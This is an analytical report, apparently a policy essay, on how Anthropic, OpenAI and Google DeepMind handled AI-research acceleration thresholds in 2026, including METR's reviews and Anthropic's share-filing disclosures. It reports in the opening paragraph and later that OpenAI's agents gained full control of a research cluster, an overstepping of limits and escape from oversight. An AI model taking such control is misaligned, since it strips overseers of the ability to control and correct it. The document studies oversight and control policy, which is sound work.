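The available evidence suggests that companies are not ready for attacks by states. The most detailed plan for stopping such attacks, the SL5 standard, is still a draft. In July, OpenAI's agents gained full control of one of the company's research clusters. They started inside the company's network, while an outside attacker would first have to get in. But a state could get the same access by recruiting or threatening an employee, and it could prepare for years.

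OpenAI has since isolated its research systems more strictly and tightened access to model weights. These measures should make theft harder, but nobody has published a test of them against an attack on the scale assumed in the standard.

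## What happened when a company neared its threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated research had its first real test in 2026. In August the company said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In November it told investors that it had met the threshold, and a week later it set a price range for its share sale.

### From "not yet" to "met"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, assesses the dangers from the company's models as of July 15. By then Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2".

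Anthropic was less sure in the private version, which it showed to METR. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. At that pace, two years' progress takes a year and five or six days. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

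Anthropic changed its account again while preparing to sell shares to the public, which required it to file a document with the US Securities and Exchange Commission warning investors about the risks. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that risks took up 93 of the 335 pages in the first version. One was that models might develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the first version with the two that followed.

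| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 14 | Anthropic publishes its Risk Report |
| October 26 | In its first filing, Anthropic warns that it may not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| November 2 | Anthropic adds that this has already happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" its threshold |
| November 5 | METR publishes its review of the Risk Report, along with its wider assessment of Anthropic's pace |
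| November 6 | Cotra concludes that Anthropic appears to have crossed the threshold already |
| November 9 | Anthropic judges that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| November 10 | Anthropic tells investors that it has "made a determination that we have met this threshold" |

Anthropic based the November 10 determination on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

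### Whether Anthropic had doubled its pace

Some of the apparent disagreement comes from people judging different dates. In its review, METR found it plausible that the July 15 models had crossed what it called Anthropic's "early warning threshold", but most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not. Cotra relied on METR's other publication from that day, which estimated Anthropic's pace in October. She could be right about the autumn even if those researchers were right about July.

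Cotra compared METR's findings with two of the policy's conditions, that overall progress has doubled and that automation is plausibly responsible. The policy also requires that the trend seem likely to produce greater acceleration. METR found no obvious bottleneck, which supports this condition, although Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

The baseline is a more serious problem for Cotra's reading. METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with the company's pace from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy's baseline is the fastest pace the company had sustained without significant help from AI. If that pace was 10 per cent faster than METR's baseline, a speed-up of 1.9 times would be only about 1.7 times under the policy's baseline.

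Anthropic's November 9 statement was about one model and its November 10 statement was about the company's progress across models, which explains why they seem to conflict. A model would also meet the policy's threshold if it could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost, and Anthropic thought Mythos 5.2 was not close to that. Mowshowitz quotes Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's figures that AI research at the company will plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of 2027.

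A company can act earlier if it relies on expectations instead of waiting for benchmark scores, and Anthropic acknowledged in the filing that much of its evidence came from such "lagging indicators". But outsiders cannot check the forecast. Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and it had redacted forecasts for future models from METR's assessment.

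If Anthropic crossed the threshold by July 15, it took almost four months to say so. In that time, a company working at twice its old pace makes as much progress as it used to make in about eight months.

### Why METR still judged the risk low

METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July 15 models was low, even though it thought they might have crossed the threshold. Both can be true because the threshold measures how fast models improve, while the risk also depends on what they can already do and how well the company controls them. A company can double its pace while its current models are still too weak, or too closely monitored, to cause a catastrophe, so the threshold can serve as a warning while the risk is still low.

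By the same reasoning, METR's finding holds only for a limited time. It was about the models Anthropic had in mid-July, and a company progressing at twice its old pace soon has much better ones. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic was also less confident in its own rating in August than before, partly because its best tests of research tasks had become too easy for its models.

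Low present risk is a reasonable argument against an emergency halt, but a weaker one against slowing down to prepare, since early warnings are meant to allow time for that. Davidson's proposal would have called for more at this point. Davidson wanted companies to pause once their software was improving at twice the old pace, unless they already had strong safeguards, and Cotra assumed that Anthropic's was improving about two to three times as fast as before.

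### What the policy required

Crossing the threshold does not by itself require Anthropic to stop. The policy requires a delay in two situations, and neither clearly applied in November. The first is when Anthropic is clearly far ahead and cannot yet show that it has contained catastrophic risk, but Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were the two highest scorers on Epoch AI's index. The second is when every close competitor has strong safeguards that Anthropic has not matched, but OpenAI had lost control of some of its agents only four months earlier.

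The policy does set out work that Anthropic plans to do by itself. Zinner describes several parts of it:

- Anthropic would record all critical AI development work and use AI to look for threats from insiders, both people and AI systems. The company calls this "eyes on everything".
- It would test its models' alignment systematically, by examining their internal workings and by trying to provoke bad behaviour.
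- It would aim to find more ways around the safeguards on its public models than all the outsiders it pays to look for them.
- It would pursue ambitious research on security, and report its progress in risk reports that outsiders review.

The record of development work is the part most relevant to automated research. Anthropic warned investors that as Claude speeds up the company's work, people may lose sight of some processes and find them hard to understand and control. A complete record would help staff reconstruct what an agent did, but someone would still have to understand it.

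The policy also contains more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, about which Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic said in the November 10 filing that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold, and that further reports would follow. A week earlier, it had told investors that it had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human supervision and understanding, even if that became technically possible. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026), it was considering policy changes to preserve human control. Its most concrete new limit that month was the 14-day wait before a new model can help with research on more capable ones.

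### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists the thresholds for both automating and accelerating AI research as "not reached", according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. FutureSearch put the chance that Google DeepMind reports crossing a threshold before the end of 2027 at about 31 per cent. Outsiders cannot easily test the finding on acceleration, because Google DeepMind's framework gives neither a number nor a baseline. Google DeepMind could therefore have the same speed-up as Anthropic and reasonably reach the opposite conclusion.

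OpenAI set its Critical level for self-improvement at five times the 2024 pace of progress, sustained for several months, so a doubling like Anthropic's would fall far short. The pretraining figures OpenAI published in November don't show how close it is to that level. OpenAI is much closer to its lower level, High. The automated research intern it announced in September closely resembles the capable assistant in the definition of High, but reaching that level calls for stronger security rather than a halt.

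OpenAI did act on a threshold for a different danger, cybersecurity. On August 7 it announced that it had paused parts of the development of its next model, Astra, after the model crossed the Critical threshold, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). On August 18, OpenAI said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. X-Risk Daily linked this decision to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI has since released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

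A hacking threshold is easier to act on than a speed threshold. Testers can give a model a network to break into and see whether it succeeds. To establish that progress has doubled in speed, a company has to compare many models over several years and then decide what caused the change. A recent attack had also shown what OpenAI's models could do, while Anthropic was responding to a trend that had not yet caused a comparable accident.

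### Uncertainty near the line

The response may not have been firmer because nobody could tell exactly when Anthropic's pace had doubled. The interval around METR's main estimate, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how the difficulty of the test questions varies gave a wider range, and METR thought most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

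Because of this uncertainty, the required level of proof matters as much as the threshold itself. Suppose the interval always had the same proportions. Two companies could then both claim to follow a twofold threshold, even if one acted at a central estimate of about 1.4, when the interval first included two, and the other waited until about 2.5, when the whole interval was above two.

The cause of the speed-up was also uncertain, and Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of it came from AI. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. The policy requires only that automation plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, so this disagreement did not by itself rule out a finding that the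 threshold had been met.

Uncertainty is a good explanation for the cautious language in August, but it cannot explain what happened after November 10, because by then Anthropic had accepted that it had met the threshold.

### A company that judges itself

Anthropic defines the threshold, holds the evidence and decides whether it has crossed the threshold. It changed the definition during the period covered by the August report, which lists the updated research threshold among the policy changes since the previous report. It also chose the public wording that made its estimate look further from the threshold than it was.

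Outside review corrected some of this, but Anthropic set the terms. In May, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have rejected the company's conclusion about the risk from automated research if the February report had been its only evidence. METR also reviewed the August report's section on misalignment. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto the review. The company made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic heavily redacted the November assessment, however, which left readers relying on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

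Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the scaling policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. This concern is reasonable, since helping every company accelerate would defeat the purpose of the review. But it doesn't explain why the public version of the August report omitted how close the estimate was to two, which would have taught rivals very little.

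There is also evidence that Anthropic did not simply judge in its own favour. It showed METR the less certain private report and let METR publish the figure of 1.97. Five days later it declared that it had met the threshold, although it could have pointed to the wide range of estimates and waited. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* credits the company with disclosing much that it did not have to, some of it alarming.

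Legal pressure may have helped, because investors can sue a company over a misleading statement in a share filing. This gave Anthropic a strong reason to update its wording there. Readers of its safety reports have much less power to hold it to account. Letting Anthropic judge itself therefore seems to have affected how early and clearly the public learned of the crossing more than whether the company eventually admitted it.

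### Competition

Competition explains more of what happened after Anthropic crossed the threshold, because the company had already accounted for competition in its policy. Anthropic argues that pausing alone would only let less careful developers set the pace. If so, meeting the threshold is a reason to add safeguards and seek common rules, but not to pause alone.

Anthropic also has a commercial reason to continue. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the first filing as a plan built around "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI. He also sees it as a warning that the business would lose to its rivals without this. In their letter to prospective shareholders, however, the founders wrote that they had started Anthropic largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. The company presented the share sale as a step towards reducing the risks.

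*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had signed commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all for computing. At that rate, total revenue would take about 13 years to match the commitments. The company therefore needs to keep growing quickly, and a long pause could make that impossible. On November 17 it proposed to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which would raise roughly $58 billion to $64 billion for the company and selling shareholders.

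None of this proves that Anthropic made its decision for financial reasons. By Mowshowitz's count, it had $131 billion on hand in October, so it could have afforded a pause of several weeks. A short pause would mainly have weakened its position against OpenAI and other competitors.

OpenAI faced the same rivals in August and still paused parts of its work. Competition therefore does not rule out every pause, at least when the pause is short, the danger is easy to demonstrate and the company has promised to halt. By contrast, when Anthropic met its speed threshold, the danger was still a forecast, nobody could tell how long a pause would need to last, and the company had nine months earlier withdrawn its unconditional promise to stop.
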